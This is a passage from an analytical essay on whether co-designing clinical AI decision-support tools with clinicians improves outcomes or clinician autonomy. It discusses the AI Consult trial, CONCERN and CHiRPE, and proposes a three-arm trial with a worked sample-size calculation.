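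Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published that trial in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, to work with or without AI Consult. Among more than 9,000 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but this was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval 45% lower to 8% higher). The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. However, a panel of family physicians rated the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans better with AI Consult.

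The trial did not measure autonomy as an outcome. Agweyu and colleagues describe it as part of the design, since clinicians could accept, change or ignore the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and found that clinicians had followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Clinicians could evidently depart from the advice when treating real patients, and most projects lack even this evidence.

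The panel judged 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but considered the clinician's response justified in only 28% of cases. Some clinicians may not have exercised judgment at all. Korom and colleagues point out that an unresolved red alert can mean the clinician did not see it, did not read it or chose not to act on it.

Their own study covered an earlier rollout, with 39,849 visits. Physicians who did not know which visits had involved the tool found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. In the first month, though, these clinicians left red alerts unresolved almost as often as colleagues who could not see the alerts. The rate fell substantially after Penda began coaching clinicians and telling each one their rate of visits "left in red" and which tenth of their peers they fell into.

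Managers had good reason to do this, because they had reviewed the alerts and found them generally sound. But in the rankings, a clinician who rejects a bad alert for a valid reason gets the same mark as one who ignores a good alert. This mildly penalizes clinicians for overriding the tool, though Korom and colleagues present the rankings as encouragement. A reader who looked only for the word "autonomy" would miss this penalty. Agweyu and colleagues say their trial added no incentives to follow the advice.

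As the rollout went on, the share of visits in which clinicians with the tool triggered a red alert also fell, from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians improving their own practice. Clinicians may also have learned how to write notes that avoid alerts, and only a test with the tool switched off could separate the two explanations.

OpenAI, which makes the language model in AI Consult, paid for the rollout study, chose the physicians who rated the visits, and took part in the analysis and reporting. The trial was more independent. The Gates Foundation funded it, and OpenAI's only role was giving Penda computing credits and technical advice to develop the tool. Two of the trial's researchers hold stock options in Penda. The panel decided which treatments had failed without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult.

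AI Consult therefore has evidence at levels 3 and 4, which supports the claim that clinicians could still ignore its advice. It doesn't show that co-design was the reason, since clinicians can ignore any advisory pop-up. The co-design looks closer to consultation, because Penda's clinical quality team wrote the specifications, while frontline clinicians contributed through live testing, surveys and online discussions.

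### Why participation's own effect is hard to isolate

A co-designed tool usually differs in several ways from the tools it is compared with. In the first version of AI Consult, clinicians had to press a button to get feedback. The second version checked every visit automatically and added the traffic-light colours, and Penda followed it with coaching and rankings. Any of these changes could have reduced errors. Clinicians' requests changed AICare's model as well as its screen. A team that can spend six years with senior doctors probably also has better data and more patient funders than most teams.

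Even excellent results for patients may not show how much the design process contributed. CONCERN, an early-warning system based on nurses' documentation, went through extensive user-centred design, according to AMIA, an American association for medical informatics. AMIA also reports that the system reduced the risk of death by 35.6% in a study at two health systems. But the study tested the whole system, so it could not separate the effect of the design process from everything else.

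That result also doesn't show that nurses gained control. The trial protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, lists aims related to patient outcomes and usability. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, the lead researcher Sarah Rossetti says that CONCERN makes "nurses' expert instincts visible to the entire care team". That could give nurses more influence. But a nurse who checks a patient more often can raise the risk score without meaning to raise an alarm, and she has no more say over the tool than before.

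The most useful studies would compare explanations designed with clinicians to explanations designed without them. A brief search found one direct example. The search consisted of one topic search of arXiv preprints from 2025 onwards and title searches in PubMed and on the web, so a fuller search might find others.

CHiRPE predicts a person's risk of psychosis from the transcript of a clinical interview. In *CHiRPE*, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 28 psychiatrists, psychologists and trained research assistants to rate how interpretable its explanations were on a scale of 1 to 5. Two standard SHAP displays, a bar chart of single words and a transcript with coloured words, scored 2.18 and 2.50. The new formats, which grouped the SHAP values by symptom or turned them into short texts, scored between 3.71 and 4.32. A chart with a written summary scored highest.

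The gap is large, and a psychiatrist would understandably prefer "ideas of guilt" to a list of disconnected words. But these are opinions from a ten-minute questionnaire, and the raters made no decisions. The standard displays were also a weak comparison, because a competent developer working alone might well have thought of grouping words by symptom. The team describes the new formats as "co-developed with clinicians" in the abstract, but writes in the methods section that it introduced them "in consultation with clinicians".

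The best-rated formats also contained text, which may have improved their ratings regardless of who designed them. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with another attribution method among medical students and members of the public. The other method seemed to produce better understanding and more trust. But once the researchers accounted for format, it had a clear advantage only when its text version was compared with SHAP's chart, so participants probably preferred the text rather than the method itself.

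*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) comes closer to measuring decisions. Clinicians accepted a tool's advice more when it came with a clinical explanation than when they saw the result alone or the result with SHAP. This shows the effect of adding a clinical explanation, but not whether clinicians need to help write it. Higher acceptance is also an improvement only when the advice is right.

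### A trial with three arms

A trial could separate these effects for the ward tool. Two teams would get the same model, budget and eight weeks, and each would have to produce an explanation of at most 40 words with one chart. One team would include nurses and doctors, who would vote on the final version. The other would consist of developers, who could read published design advice but not consult clinicians.

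The researchers then recruit clinicians who were on neither team and randomise them to see the prediction alone, with the developers' explanation, or with the co-designed explanation. All get the same ten minutes of training, and nobody tells them who designed what they see.

Each clinician assesses 30 past patients, and the tool is wrong about ten of them. The main measure is how often clinicians reject the wrong advice. The researchers also record how often clinicians accept correct advice.

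Suppose that clinicians refuse 50% of the wrong advice with the developers' explanation, and that the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 65% with the co-designed one. The number of wrong-advice decisions needed in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.65 − 0.50)² ≈ 167

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning the trial would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five.

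Ten decisions by one doctor provide less information than single decisions by ten doctors, because a sceptical doctor tends to be sceptical throughout. If the correlation between one clinician's decisions is 0.1, each arm needs 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many decisions as it would if they were independent. That is about 317 decisions per arm, which requires 32 clinicians per arm and 96 in all. Nobody will know the correlation in advance, and at 0.2 the trial would need 47 clinicians per arm.

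These figures cover only the comparison between the two explanations. To compare all three pairs of arms, with a stricter significance level for each, the trial would need about 43 clinicians per arm, assuming the original correlation.

Most studies of explanations are far smaller. AICare's main test had 16 participants, and the eye prototype had five. Bergomi and colleagues had ten, of whom only two volunteered to think aloud. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* (2026) had five clinicians from one institution rate SHAP explanations, and sensibly treats the result as a source of hypotheses. A study that split 16 clinicians between two arms, with each making ten wrong-advice decisions, could reliably detect a rise from 50% only if it reached about 78%.

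The study would need fewer clinicians if each one tried both explanations, but what they learned from the first would affect how they read the second. Recruiting 96 clinicians is realistic, since the AI Consult trial had 103. AICare's participants took about two minutes a case, so 30 cases would take each clinician about an hour.

The trial would compare only one co-designed explanation with one other, so a gifted designer on either team could decide the result. Conclusions about co-design in general would require several teams of each kind. The trial would also produce level 2 evidence about judgment, but no evidence about whether a ward doctor can stop a review. To study that, researchers could randomise wards instead, giving some a staff committee with power over the threshold and the override rules.

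### Reasons to involve clinicians anyway

Defenders of participation can reply that much of its value would go unmeasured in such a trial, because clinicians may have prevented the worst mistakes before the two finished explanations are tested.

Penda changed AI Consult in several ways in response to testing and feedback. It first considered checking a visit only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but testing showed that by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back. The first screens showed nothing when there was no problem, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming, and Penda added the green tick. Early versions also raised too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history. Feedback helped Penda stop the tool from asking for tests that its clinics did not offer. When staff shadowed clinicians, they found that responses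 had become too slow to be useful, and engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.

These are real benefits, and the faults were easier to fix than they would have been after a full launch. But ordinary user testing would have caught many of these faults, so the benefits are a better argument for involving clinicians early than for giving them a vote.

The argument from fairness does support a vote. On the democratic view behind participatory design, the night nurse is owed a say in the ward tool because it will change her shifts and she may have to answer for how she acts on its alerts. She would still be owed that say if a trial found that the co-designed explanation did no better than the developers' one. Similarly, staff can reasonably expect a say in their rota without first proving that this improves it.

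This is a good argument, but many projects that might appeal to it do not do what it requires. If nurses are owed a say because the tool changes their work, they are owed a say in the decisions that change their work most, such as whether to have the tool, where to set the threshold and who can cancel a review. A workshop about the bars on the screen gives them only a small part of that say.

The hospital also has a duty to its patients, which being fair to staff does not fulfill. If the co-designed explanation led clinicians to accept more bad advice, patients would be harmed even if the process had been fair. The hospital would then have to share the test results with the nurses and doctors who had voted for the explanation, and ask them to change it.
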